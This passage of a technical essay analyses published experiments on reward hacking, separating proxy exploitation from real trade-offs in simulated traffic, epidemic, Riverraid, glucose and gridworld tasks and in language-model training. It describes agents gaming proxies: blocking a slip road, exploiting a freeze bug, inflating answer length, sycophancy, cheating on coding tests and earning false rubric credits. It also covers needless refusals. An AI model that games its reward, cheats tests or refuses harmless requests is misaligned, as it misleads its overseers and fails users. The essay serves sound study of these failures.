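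As with the comparison policies, the check is to retest on fresh shifts, where a score inflated by luck will fall. A policy that exploits a reward model's consistent overrating of certain outputs will score just as high on the retest, and only a separate measurement will reveal the error. Noise of the kind in the formula can explain only a smaller gain than expected. As Gao and colleagues point out, the true score would still rise with the proxy score if this noise were the only problem, so a decline that persists in fresh runs must have another cause.

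**Differences between random seeds.** One training run may do badly by chance, which is another reason to train with several seeds. If rises and falls were equally likely, all five runs would end below the base policy about 3% of the time. The size of the drop matters too. In the traffic setting in *Correlated Proxies*, policies trained on the proxy alone had a median true reward of −57.4 thousand, with a standard deviation of 3.5 thousand across five seeds. The base policy scored −2.3 thousand, so seed variation is very unlikely to explain the gap.

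**Too little training.** A robot may learn to drive fast before it learns to corner. Halfway through training it might deliver six parcels at a safety of 2, and a month later seven at a safety of 4. Someone who stopped halfway would see an apparent trade-off. To check for this, the company can train for longer or compare the robot with one trained on G for the same length of time, as in the dominance test. In the epidemic setting in *Correlated Proxies*, the median true reward was −29.6 after training on the proxy and −2.7 after training on the true reward, compared with −12.3 for the base policy, so the learning algorithm could evidently find a much better policy than the one it learned from the proxy.

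**Forgetting.** Training can erase skills that it doesn't exercise. Suppose the base policy handles fragile parcels well, but the training shifts contain none. The robot gets faster with ordinary parcels and starts to drop fragile ones, but the drops show up only in the held-out test. Its scans are genuine, and it didn't have to lose its skill with fragile parcels to get faster with ordinary ones. The company can check for forgetting by mixing some fragile parcels into the training shifts. If the robot recovers the skill and keeps its extra deliveries, forgetting is the likely explanation. If it can recover the skill only by slowing down, the cause is a trade-off.

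**A change in test conditions can lower G.** The company might train its robot in spring and test it in December, when the aisles are crowded. It should run the base policy under the same December conditions, because a similar fall in G would point to the season. It should also record the proxy score during the test. Researchers sometimes compare a proxy score from training with a held-out score from different conditions, and that difference alone may make the two appear to conflict. If scans also fall in December, both the proxy and G indicate that the robot is doing worse.

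"Distribution shift" covers this case, but people also use the term when optimisation itself moves a policy into situations where the proxy is inaccurate. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with a reward model trained on data in which longer answers are always better. Optimisation then produces answers so long that extra length no longer helps, but the reward model still rewards it. This is exploitation even though the cause is a shift in distribution. Running the base policy on the same prompts helps separate the two meanings, since its answers would be no longer than before.

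**A faulty held-out measure.** The held-out score itself may be wrong. Suppose the safety sensor records every fast movement as a near miss, and the robot has learned to drive fast only in empty aisles. Its safety score from the sensor is 1, but human inspectors would give it a 4. With nine deliveries, its real G is 15, above the base policy's 12.5, so the apparent trade-off is a measurement error.

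If the gold score is a faulty measure, it can also keep rising while the answers get worse. Gao and colleagues warn that their gold model captures only the gap between the proxy and the labels, and that there may be another gap between the labels and what people want. For instance, human raters may choose answers that only appear to do what they asked for.

The company can ask inspectors to score a random sample of shifts from both the base policy and the trained robot, without telling them which is which. It should then compare the sensor's error under the two policies. If the sensor reads two points too low for both, the measured change in safety is unaffected. If it is accurate for the base policy but reads three points too low for the trained robot, it will show a decline in safety that didn't happen.

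## The tests applied to simulated control experiments

Exploitation and trade-offs should be easiest to tell apart in simulated control tasks. A simulator tracks every car, patient or plane, so researchers can score each component separately, repair a fault and train again. But few published experiments report those scores, so a diagnosis usually has to rely on a description of what the agent did.

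### Nine proxies and five declines

Pan and colleagues trained agents of varying capability on each of their nine proxies. They mainly varied the size of the neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task. In some tasks they also varied the length of training, how finely the agent could control its actions, or how much it could observe. A "fall" in the true reward therefore usually means that larger networks did worse than smaller ones trained on the same proxy. The larger networks may still have done at least as well as a policy people already accepted, which is the comparison *Correlated Proxies* uses.

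| Task | How the proxy differs from the true reward | Type of error | True reward fell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Misweighting | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Ontological | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Scope | Yes |
| COVID | Too small a penalty for health costs | Misweighting | No |
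| COVID | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on movement | Misweighting | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting included | Ontological | No |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces cost | Ontological | Yes |

The true reward fell for one of the four misweightings, three of the four ontological errors and the single scope error. Nine cases are too few to show that wrong weights are less harmful than wrong quantities. If four of the eight misweighted and ontological proxies were bound to fail and the type of error made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about half the time. The researchers also built the proxies themselves, so the proportions don't estimate how often proxies fail in general.

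Some of the "no" entries are doubtful as well. Riverraid is an Atari game in which the player flies a plane along a river. In the misweighted version, the true reward is higher for longer survival and smoother movement, but the proxy gives smoothness too little weight. Pan and colleagues report that training longer on this proxy first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Their table still has a "no" for this proxy, probably because its entries describe what happened as the networks grew. If a decline during training also counts as failure, six of the nine proxies failed, including half of the misweightings.

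Their anomaly-detection benchmark raises a similar doubt. It includes ten policies trained on a misweighted reward in the merging task, and one of the researchers labelled seven of them problematic. That reward appears to be the one with too small a penalty for acceleration, which is marked "no" in the table. The two results are compatible, because the labels compared policies with one another and some policies will always score lower than the rest. But a "no" doesn't mean that every policy trained on the proxy was acceptable.

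### Traffic merging

In the merging task, the agent controls a few cars among many simulated human drivers, and the proxy is average speed. The larger networks raised average speed by stopping a car on the slip road. *Correlated Proxies*, which repeats the experiment, adds in its appendix that the stopped car blocks the cars behind it.

This strategy works because of a difference between two averages. A car travelling at speed v covers a road of length d in time d/v, so

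average commute = d × average of (1/v)

The proxy uses the average of v instead. As one car out of many slows to a halt, the average speed falls by only that car's share, while that car's 1/v grows without limit.

Suppose 21 cars have to cover 3 km, and one of them is on a slip road. If that car merges, everyone travels at 25 metres per second and arrives in 120 seconds. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 30 metres per second and arrive in 100 seconds. The average speed rises from 25 to 28.6 metres per second. But if the stopped car has been waiting for an hour, the average commute so far is 267 seconds, more than double the 120 seconds when it merges.

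The size of the loss depends on how long the simulation runs. In this example, the average commute stays below 120 seconds until the stopped car has waited for 520 seconds, so an eight-minute simulation would record the blocked slip road as an improvement. The appendix to *Correlated Proxies* describes the true reward as falling for as long as the car is stopped. The very low traffic score in the paper therefore reflects the length of the run as well as the harm done.

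Pan and colleagues present average speed and average commute time as two ways to measure congestion, so commute time is a same-quantity check. It got worse while average speed, the proxy, improved, which favours exploitation. The result could also be called a trade-off, because twenty drivers get home sooner when one is delayed. If the designers had listed the commutes of highway drivers and slip-road drivers as separate components, neither outcome would dominate the other. The speedometers were accurate throughout, so the fault lies in using average speed to represent how quickly people reach their destinations.

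*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, which reuses the same environments, lists the components of the proxy and true rewards. The proxy combines speed, acceleration and the gap between cars with weights of 1, 1 and 0.1. The true reward replaces speed with commute time and keeps the other terms and all the weights the same. Training on the true reward is therefore the same as repairing the faulty term and training again. In *Correlated Proxies*, this raised the median true reward from −57.4 thousand to −0.9 thousand, which is strong evidence that the speed term caused the blocking.

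The missing measurement is the commute time of each group of drivers under each policy. It would show how much the highway drivers gained, and whether a policy that let the car merge could have given them most of that gain.

Pan and colleagues don't describe what the agents did under the other two failed traffic proxies, so these are harder to diagnose. Agents trained on the proxy that counts speed only near the merge might have moved congestion elsewhere, which would be exploitation if the designers meant that stretch of road to represent the whole network. Speeds and commute times outside the stretch would show whether this happened. The proxy with too small a penalty for lane changes looks like a trade-off between faster journeys and fewer lane changes, but reducing lane changes may not be a real objective. Knox and colleagues classed such penalties as shaping terms, and Pan and colleagues'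 table lists the aim in traffic as reducing commutes and accelerations.

### COVID restrictions

The COVID task simulates an epidemic in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. Each day the agent sees test results but not the true number of infections. It then raises, lowers or maintains the restrictions, which have five stages. The proxy covers health and the economy but leaves out political cost.

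The larger network imposed restrictions early, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues use these two figures to represent public health and economic health. They expect the policy to be unpopular because it restricts people before there are visible signs of an outbreak. On this description, the policy makes real gains in public and economic health but loses political support, which suggests a trade-off rather than reward hacking.

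Another of their results suggests that some of the political cost was unnecessary. When they increased the rate of random testing, which gave the agent better information, the proxy score stayed about the same and the true reward fell slightly. The two rewards differ only in political cost, so that cost must have risen without any gain in the proxy. An agent with more test results could presumably ignore some of them and behave as before. If the drop in true reward is more than noise, the better-informed policy was a bad compromise, even though it exploited nothing.

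The rerun may have produced a different policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who trained on the same proxy, describe an agent that keeps restrictions high even when infections are low. That would harm both the economy and political support, and could improve only health. The weights listed in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* make such a policy plausible, since infections have a weight of 10 and a low level of restrictions has a weight of only 0.1. The components may be in very different units, though, so the weights alone don't prove it. The case for a trade-off that benefits both health and the economy therefore rests on Pan and colleagues' policy and may not apply to later ones.

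In this task, unlike in the warehouse, the two totals would reveal something about the components. According to the same list, the true reward is the proxy plus a political term with a weight of 10. Subtracting the proxy score from the true score therefore gives the political term exactly. Suppose *Correlated Proxies* used the same formula. Its median true reward was −12.26 for the base policy and −29.57 after training on the proxy, a drop of 17.31. If training raised the proxy score by g, the political term must have fallen by 17.31 + g, and the trained policy beats the base policy whenever the weight on political cost is below

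10g / (17.31 + g)

If g were 3, the break-even weight would be about 1.5. Someone who gave political cost a seventh of the weight it has in the true reward would then prefer the trained policy. The main results table gives only the true rewards, so readers can't calculate the actual break-even weight from it.

The experiment lacks a run that minimises infections and restrictions while keeping political cost no higher than under the base policy. If that run achieved nearly the same health and economic results as the proxy-trained policy, the political loss was mostly unnecessary. If it did much worse on both, the gains required the loss.

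### The stationary plane in Riverraid

One Riverraid proxy rewards the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, which Pan and colleagues call a pacifist run. The true reward is the game score, which normally comes from destroying enemies. Both rewards rose with network size, although one would expect them to conflict. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and collected points by passing checkpoints. The table therefore has a "no" for this proxy.

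Some agents, however, found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of a level while the simulator keeps running. A plane that never moves doesn't crash and doesn't need to shoot, so it earns a high pacifist reward. This is exploitation by almost any definition, because the proxy was supposed to reward skilful flying and these agents didn't fly. Dharna and colleagues would probably class it as breaking the intended limits of the environment rather than gaming the reward, but in either case the higher proxy reward doesn't reflect better flying.

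A proxy can pass the test on the true reward even when some agents exploit it, because averages can hide them. Suppose small networks score 500 points and large ones score 1,000, except for one large network in ten that sits still and scores nothing. The large networks still average 900, so the true reward appears to rise with size.

Pan and colleagues don't report how many agents used the bug, what game scores those agents got or whether most of them were large networks. Counting the frames in which the plane moved would identify every case. Fixing the bug and retraining would then show whether those agents learn to fly or find another way to survive without playing.

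With the misweighted Riverraid proxy, true reward rose and then fell during training, probably because of a trade-off between survival and smooth flying. But the total reward alone can't establish that, and the description doesn't rule out that the bug contributed. If the bug was also in that version, a stationary plane would have survived with perfectly smooth movement and scored well on both rewards. The held-out score would then have the same fault as the proxy. Researchers would need separate figures for survival and smoothness, along with the movement count.

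### Blood-glucose control with the labels reversed

In the glucose task, the agent decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. Pan and colleagues use a medical measure of risk as the proxy. Their true reward is the expected cost of treatment, from the point of view of a patient who can't afford the safest care. Their table lists the objective as minimising health risk, but the text is clear that cost is the true reward.

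The larger networks reduced the risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar) more than the smaller ones did, and they used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced a visit to the emergency room at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and found that the larger network's treatment cost more overall. With those prices,

expected cost = $1,350 × visits + $0.32 × units

One visit costs about as much as 4,200 units. The finding that the larger network's treatment was more expensive therefore implies that it used more than 4,200 extra units for every visit it prevented. A patient who normally needs 40 units a day would take about fifteen weeks to use 4,200 units.

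This exchange rate includes only the financial cost of an emergency visit. A patient who would pay a further $1,850 to avoid its danger and distress should accept up to 10,000 extra units of insulin per visit prevented. If the larger network used 6,000, it would cost more than it saved but still be the better treatment for this patient. Which network is better depends on how much the patient values health, and the health gain appears to be real, so the evidence favours a trade-off rather than reward hacking. Pan and colleagues report neither the extra insulin used nor the number of visits prevented, so readers can't calculate how highly a patient must value health for the larger network to be better.

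*Correlated Proxies* cites Pan and colleagues as the origin of this environment but reverses their labels, making health the true reward and using a proxy that puts the cost of insulin first. Its appendix gives the same labels, so the reversal isn't a slip in the main text. Pan and colleagues' appendix, which was supposed to contain full details of the tasks, has plots and correlations but no reward formulas, so it can't explain the mismatch between their table and their text. Their labels are still in little doubt, because their calculation with the two prices makes sense only if cost is the true reward. Later work follows the reversed version. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* uses expected patient cost as the proxy and a blood-glucose measure as the true reward, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also treat health as the objective.

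As a result, a policy trained to protect the patient's health is an example of misalignment in one paper and the standard of good performance in another. The papers may use different algorithms and measures of health, but they differ mainly in which quantity the researchers chose to call the true objective. Neither choice is absurd, since a patient who rations insulin because of its price has different priorities from a hospital that doesn't pay for it.

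Each version also judges the policy on only one of two relevant quantities, health and cost. Measuring only health ignores any money saved and makes any loss of health look like failure. If the test measures only cost, the patient's health matters only when it affects spending. A designer who trains an agent to save money presumably wants to save money, so the test should include both quantities, with an exchange rate between them.

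The reversed version could involve exploitation too. Too little insulin leads to high blood sugar, which can also put someone with type 1 diabetes in hospital. Pan and colleagues' price for a hospital visit covers hypoglycaemia, which too much insulin causes. If the later experiments kept the same cost formula, an agent could lower its measured cost by giving less insulin and leaving the patient with high blood sugar, because the formula would omit the cost of the consequences. The agent would spend less on insulin but might not reduce total treatment costs. Whether that is exploitation depends on whether the designers meant the proxy to measure spending on insulin or the whole cost of the illness.

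To settle both versions, researchers would need to know how much insulin each policy used, how long the patient's blood sugar was low and how long it was high. They could then look for a policy that uses no more insulin than the policy suspected of reward hacking and is better for the patient's health.

### Totals from five environments

*Correlated Proxies* has the most complete set of comparison runs for these tasks. The researchers trained policies on the proxy alone and with several penalties for straying from the base policy. In four of the five environments, they also trained on the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five seeds. The last column shows the loss from training on the proxy divided by the gain from training on the true reward, both measured from the base policy.

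| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with the best penalty | True reward | Loss ÷ available gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 | 41 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 | 1.8 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 | 18 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 | 1.3 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | No run | – |

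The proxy-trained policy ended well below the base policy in all five environments. The researchers had tuned the training settings partly to ensure that reward hacking would happen without a penalty. That was reasonable for a study of penalties, but it means the declines aren't evidence of how often such failures occur.

The size of the loss doesn't help distinguish exploitation from a trade-off. The two clearest cases of exploitation, traffic and the tomato gridworld, have the largest and the smallest ratios in the last column. COVID and glucose, which look more like trade-offs, fall in between.

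The tomato gridworld is the only environment where the totals are enough for a diagnosis. Its proxy is the true reward plus a bonus for standing in the sprinkler. The true reward counts only watered tomatoes, which the proxy was also meant to measure. The robot has nothing else to gain, so a higher proxy score with fewer watered tomatoes must be exploitation. Training on the true reward removes only the sprinkler bonus, so it serves as the repair test, and it more than made up the loss.

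The best penalised policy beat even the policy trained on the true reward. The full results suggest that its higher score was not a lucky pick from many settings. With the chi-squared penalty on how often the robot visits each situation, three neighbouring penalty strengths and two versions of the penalty all gave medians between 9.04 and 9.17. A more likely explanation is that the penalty carried useful information. The researchers made the base policy by training on the true reward and then adding a 10% chance of a random action, so a robot that stays close to it is copying a fairly good policy, whereas the policy trained on the true reward had to learn from scratch.

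At its two lowest strengths, the same chi-squared penalty lowered the median true reward to between 0.5 and 0.7, from 2.35 without a penalty. Anyone who tried only those strengths might have concluded that staying close to the base policy doesn't prevent exploitation.

The penalised scores are also higher than a designer could expect in practice. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* points out that the researchers chose the strength of each penalty by looking at the true reward, which a designer normally can't do. This matters less for diagnosis, because a comparison policy only has to show what was achievable.

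In the traffic environment, *Correlated Proxies* reports 60 combinations of penalty and penalty strength, and none has a median true reward between −42 thousand and −2.5 thousand. At one setting, the median was −1.35 thousand with a standard deviation of 30.28 thousand. Three seeds near the median and two near −57 thousand would give almost exactly that spread, so the seeds probably split between agents that merged and agents that blocked the slip road, with no behaviour in between.

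In glucose control, the scores changed gradually. Under one of the penalties, the median rose from −498 thousand through −364, −182, −101 and −62 to −49 thousand as the penalty grew stronger. This fits a trade-off that an agent can make in small steps, but it adds little to the diagnosis. The contrast with merging could come from the tasks themselves, since a dose of insulin can vary continuously and a car either merges or doesn't.

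For traffic, COVID and glucose, the table doesn't show whether any of the other policies dominates the one trained on the proxy. In glucose control, for example, the best penalised policy was far better for the patient than the policy trained on cost alone. If it also cost less, the policy trained on cost alone was a bad one. If it cost more, the company paying for the insulin would have to choose between cost and the patient's health. The table gives no costs, and the same missing information hinders any attempt to split the shortfall into a recoverable part and a part due to weighting. The language-model environment doesn't even have a run on the true reward.

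### Repairs and new weightings in later reruns

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues went further than earlier work by repairing the proxies automatically. Their method pairs runs from the proxy-trained policy with runs from a reference policy, collects judgments of which run in each pair is better, and uses them to learn a correction to add to the proxy. It then trains a new policy on the corrected reward and repeats the process. In traffic, COVID, glucose control and the tomato gridworld, policies trained on the corrected reward beat the reference policy.

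Such a repair resembles the repair test for exploitation, but its success can't show what was wrong with the proxy. The researchers simulated the human judgements using the true reward, so the correction can learn either to remove the sprinkler bonus or to subtract a political cost that the proxy left out. In the warehouse, the same method might turn C into a robot that delivers parcels or A into one that drives safely. The result would distinguish these faults only if the judges compared runs on the intended quantity alone, such as parcels delivered.

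The method works best when the proxy is too generous, meaning that it never gives a step less reward than the true reward would. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the glucose proxy breaks this assumption because it penalises good treatment for being expensive. Checking whether a proxy is too generous doesn't separate exploitation from trade-offs either. Both the tomato and COVID proxies are too generous, the first because it rewards the sprinkler and the second because it leaves out a penalty.

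They also tested whether the repairs lasted by training for longer on the corrected rewards. Performance held up or improved in the traffic and COVID experiments but eventually deteriorated in glucose control. The agent may have begun to exploit errors in the learned correction, in which case an attempt to fix a trade-off would have created an opportunity for reward hacking. Separate figures for cost and health during the extra training would help to test this.

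Their main plots can't show how severe the original failures were. They set the reference policy at 0 and a policy trained on the true reward at 1, and cut off anything below −1. By the figures in *Correlated Proxies*, all four proxy-trained policies would be off the bottom of that scale. (The paper gives the uncut scores separately.)

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* comes closest to testing how much the verdict depends on the weights. In the traffic and COVID experiments, it scores each trained policy under 1,000 random weightings of the true reward's components at each of several levels of correlation with the proxy. The paper's own policies had a higher and steadier average score than the alternatives over a wide range of correlations. The paper also reports the weights under which each policy does worst, which can point to a component that the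 policy neglects.

Averaging over many weightings hides the comparison needed for a diagnosis, because a policy could have a good average and still do worse than another policy at the weights its designers care about. The worst-case weights have a different limitation, since they cover only the listed components. In the warehouse, they would reveal A's neglect of safety but not false scans, because nobody would list false scans as something to value.

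Still, the researchers must have had most of the missing data. They need only a policy's average on each component to score it under any weighted sum. Publishing those averages for the base policy, the proxy-trained policy and a policy trained on the true reward would allow a dominance test for traffic and COVID without any new training.

### Verdicts

The table covers the seven proxies from Pan and colleagues that showed a decline or an exploit, plus the reversed glucose task and the tomato gridworld. Of the other two proxies from Pan and colleagues, one penalized acceleration too little in the traffic task and the other penalized health costs too little in the COVID task. Neither showed a decline as the networks grew.

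| Case | Reading the evidence favours | Confidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato gridworld | Exploitation | Very high | Nothing essential |
| Riverraid, stationary plane | Exploitation by some agents | High | Number of agents affected; retraining with the bug fixed |
| Traffic, speed replaces commute time | Exploitation | High | Commute times for highway and slip-road drivers |
| Traffic, speed counts only near the merge | Exploitation | Low | Speeds and commute times elsewhere |
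| Glucose, health as proxy and cost as true reward | Trade-off | Fairly high | Insulin used and emergency visits prevented |
| COVID, political cost left out | Trade-off, possibly with some waste | Moderate for Pan and colleagues' policy, low for later ones | Scores for each component; a run with a limit on political cost |
| Glucose, cost as proxy and health as true reward | Trade-off, possibly with exploitation | Low | Cost formula; time with high and low blood sugar |
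| Traffic, too small a penalty for lane changes | Trade-off | Low | Commute times and lane changes; whether lane changes are a real objective |
| Riverraid, too little weight on movement | Trade-off | Low | Separate scores for survival and smoothness |

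## The tests applied to language-model training

Researchers can rarely count what they want from a language model, such as good medical advice, the way they can count cars or doses in a simulator. The proxy is usually either a reward model trained on people's choices between answers or a rubric, which is a list of criteria that another language model checks. The held-out score often comes from a language model too, so any diagnosis depends on how far that model's judgments can be trusted.

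### Response length

Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's choices between answers. When someone asked who the president of South Africa was, one model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another replied that as of its last update it was Cyril Ramaphosa, and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, which was more up to date, more cautious and much longer. A reward model can't determine from this pair which of those qualities the person liked.

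Singhal and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of length alone by training chat models on a reward that depended only on the length of the answer, according to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026). This reproduced most of the improvement that reinforcement learning from human feedback normally brings. The result casts doubt on that improvement, but it doesn't show that the longer answers were worse, since they may also have contained more information.

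A more direct approach is to compare answers with length held fixed. One version of AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model picks the better of two answers, estimates how often a system would win if both answers were equally long. According to the same paper, this correction raised the benchmark's agreement with people's votes on a public site from 0.94 to 0.98.

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report both versions. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with several forms of reward and compared each trained model with the starting model.

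| Reward used in training | Average length | Win rate | Win rate with length controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 899 | 50% | 50% |
| Reward model's raw score | 2,008 | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Score from several merged reward models | 1,073 | 63.2% | 60.7% |
| Score rescaled to its running range | 1,159 | 70.9% | 67.0% |
| Score passed through a log-sigmoid function | 1,556 | 53.8% | 47.6% |

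A win rate of 50% means no improvement, so the gain is the distance above 50%. After correcting for length, about four-fifths of the gain remains for the merged and rescaled rewards, but none remains for the log-sigmoid reward. Training on the raw score failed on both measures, although the reward kept rising. The reward model was supposed to predict which answers people prefer, and the judge's verdicts are a check on that same quantity, so the result favours exploitation as the explanation.

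A reward can be uncorrelated with length in its training data and still give high scores to the very long answers that a new policy produces. One of the other methods tested trained only on a part of the reward designed to be uncorrelated with length. It produced the longest answers of all, averaging 3,672, and won no comparisons.

Holding length fixed can also remove a real benefit. A necessary warning about a drug interaction makes a medical answer both longer and better, and the correction may remove some of that improvement along with the effect of length. Completeness belongs on the list of components, but length doesn't, because nobody wants it for its own sake. The developer therefore needs to know whether a shorter answer could have been just as good.

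Comparison runs suggest that training can often achieve the same gains without making answers much longer. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary training doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Training with a rescaled reward raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 with answers averaging 1,178 tokens, and the paper reports that its gains matched or exceeded those of ordinary training. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how closely answers from Llama-3.1-8B overlapped with reference summaries. Ordinary training raised the overlap score from 22.8 to 24.1 and the length from 142 to 341 tokens. Their own method reached 25.0 with 157 tokens, a better result for anyone who values brevity and overlap.

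Shortening answers can do harm as well. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, subtracted a length penalty from a reward model's score:

training reward = reward model's score − λ × (tokens / 100)

As the length penalty λ rose from 0 to 8, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. At λ = 8, shortening an answer by 34 tokens adds 2.72 points to the reward, so a cut of that size raises the total reward if it lowers the reward model's score by less than 2.72. With no penalty, accuracy stayed at its starting level, so the penalty caused the drop in accuracy.

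Lamparth and colleagues conclude that training exploited a second bias of the reward model, toward confident answers, once the length penalty reduced the reward for long ones. But the lost tokens may also have helped the model answer correctly, in which case it traded accuracy for brevity. A run that limits answers to 170 tokens and rewards correct ones would help to distinguish these explanations. If accuracy stayed at 0.56, the shorter answers did not require the loss in accuracy.

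They also found that a correction for length can succeed on its own test and still leave reward dependent on length. A published method cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length across all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them the link with length was stronger than before. Because some questions need longer answers than others, the link between reward and length has to be measured among answers to the same prompt.

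### Helpfulness and harmlessness

Developers usually want a model to help its users and to refuse dangerous requests. Some conflict between these aims is unavoidable. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 requests are dangerous, and another 100, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process, only sound dangerous.

| Model | Dangerous requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
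| Answers everything | 50 | 0 |
| Refuses anything that sounds dangerous | 0 | 100 |
| Refuses only dangerous requests | 0 | 0 |

The third model dominates the second, so the second model's 100 needless refusals are a failure of training. The third also dominates the first if the developer doesn't count answering a dangerous request as helpful, because helpfulness and harmlessness then never conflict. If the developer does count it, the two aims conflict on 50 requests, and no training method can remove that conflict. A published frontier that plots average helpfulness against average harmlessness combines needless refusals with real conflicts, so it can make the needless refusals look necessary for safety.

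Beigi and colleagues provide a frontier for a related problem, sycophancy, which they measured by how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user disagreed. This raises the same question as harmlessness, in the sense of refusing dangerous requests, because in both cases a more helpful model might have to behave worse in another respect. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training | Sycophancy rate | Helpfulness |
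|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.1% | 44.8 |
| Reward model alone | 67.6% | 79.2 |
| Reward model with a penalty for straying from the starting model | 53.8% | 70.1 |
| Reward model retrained on adversarial examples | 47.6% | 72.8 |
| Reward model retrained on discovered exploits | 43.1% | 70.4 |
| Reward model with an auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 |

The conflict looks less severe when the last row is included. Among the other rows, moving from the model with 43.1% sycophancy to the most helpful one gains 8.8 points of helpfulness and adds 24.5 points of sycophancy. The last row comes from Beigi and colleagues' method, in which a second network learns to recognise exploits from the reward model's internal activity and reduces the reward for suspicious answers. Compared with that model, training on the reward model alone gains only 0.6 points of helpfulness and adds 31.2 points of sycophancy.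 For Qwen-2.5-7B, the model trained with their method was better on both measures.

Most of the apparent conflict in these experiments therefore came from the training methods. The table gives no margins of error, so even the remaining 0.6 points may be noise. The auditor also learned from examples that the researchers had validated against task-specific measures. If those measures resemble the final evaluation, the results may be too favourable.

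### Loss of ability after safety training

A model may also score lower on general tests after safety training, for several possible reasons that researchers have to distinguish. Suppose a model answers 80% of science questions correctly before safety training and 72% afterwards. If it now refuses a tenth of the questions and gets 80% of the rest right, its overall score is 0.9 × 80 = 72%. It probably knows as much science as before but refuses too often. If it refuses nothing, it may have forgotten some science, or the new behaviour may really interfere with the old. Mixing science questions into the safety training would help to distinguish these two causes.

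The design of Lamparth and colleagues' experiment is worth copying, though the experiment wasn't about safety. Besides the run without the penalty, it included two tests of knowledge. Accuracy fell on open-ended questions but didn't change on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, so a developer who used only MMLU would have found no loss of ability.

The loss of ability from reducing cheating can also depend on the method. In Beigi and colleagues' coding experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, penalising distance from the starting model cut the rate of cheating on tests from 56.9% to 43.7%, but the share of problems solved also fell, from 37.1% to 34.8%. With the auditor, cheating fell to 18.4% and the share solved rose to 38.4%. The auditor result shows that cheating can be reduced without solving fewer problems, though the distance penalty result alone would have suggested a trade-off.

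### Rubrics and independent judges

A rubric seems to avoid some of these problems because it lists what a good answer should contain. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions. During training, a language model called the verifier checked each answer against that question's rubric. A panel of three stronger models from different companies then applied the same rubrics to the same answers, so any difference between the two scores came from the checking.

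They used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they looked at the criteria for which an answer had newly gained credit and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three judges reject / weight of all new credits

With the weak verifier, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. These figures are conservative because all three judges had to reject a credit for it to count toward the rate.

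The increase alone doesn't prove that the model exploited the verifier more often. The rate can also rise because the model has run out of easy real improvements. For example, if 39 of 100 new credits are false early in training and 39 of 60 are false later, the rate rises from 39% to 65% although the number of false credits is unchanged. Stronger evidence comes from HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians. The model's HealthBench score kept improving under the strong verifier, but under the weak verifier it peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

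Even with the strong verifier, the result on medical questions depended on whether judges used the rubrics. Judges using them preferred the trained model to the starting model for 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same judges preferred the starting model for 78.4%. They also rated several qualities of the answers on a seven-point scale.

| Quality | Change after training with the strong verifier |
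|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

Neither model dominates the other on these ratings. If correctness, relevance and conciseness are weighted equally, the trained model is better only when completeness gets more than 4.5 times the weight of each. If conciseness is ignored, completeness still needs about 1.8 times the weight of correctness or relevance.

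The rubrics help explain the pattern. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to errors or unwanted material. During training, the share of criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell slightly for the second. Mahmoud and colleagues call this reward hacking because the rubrics were supposed to represent overall quality. A developer who wanted completeness for its own sake could call it a trade-off, provided the added material was true. But the number of incorrect claims also rose, so some of that material may be false.

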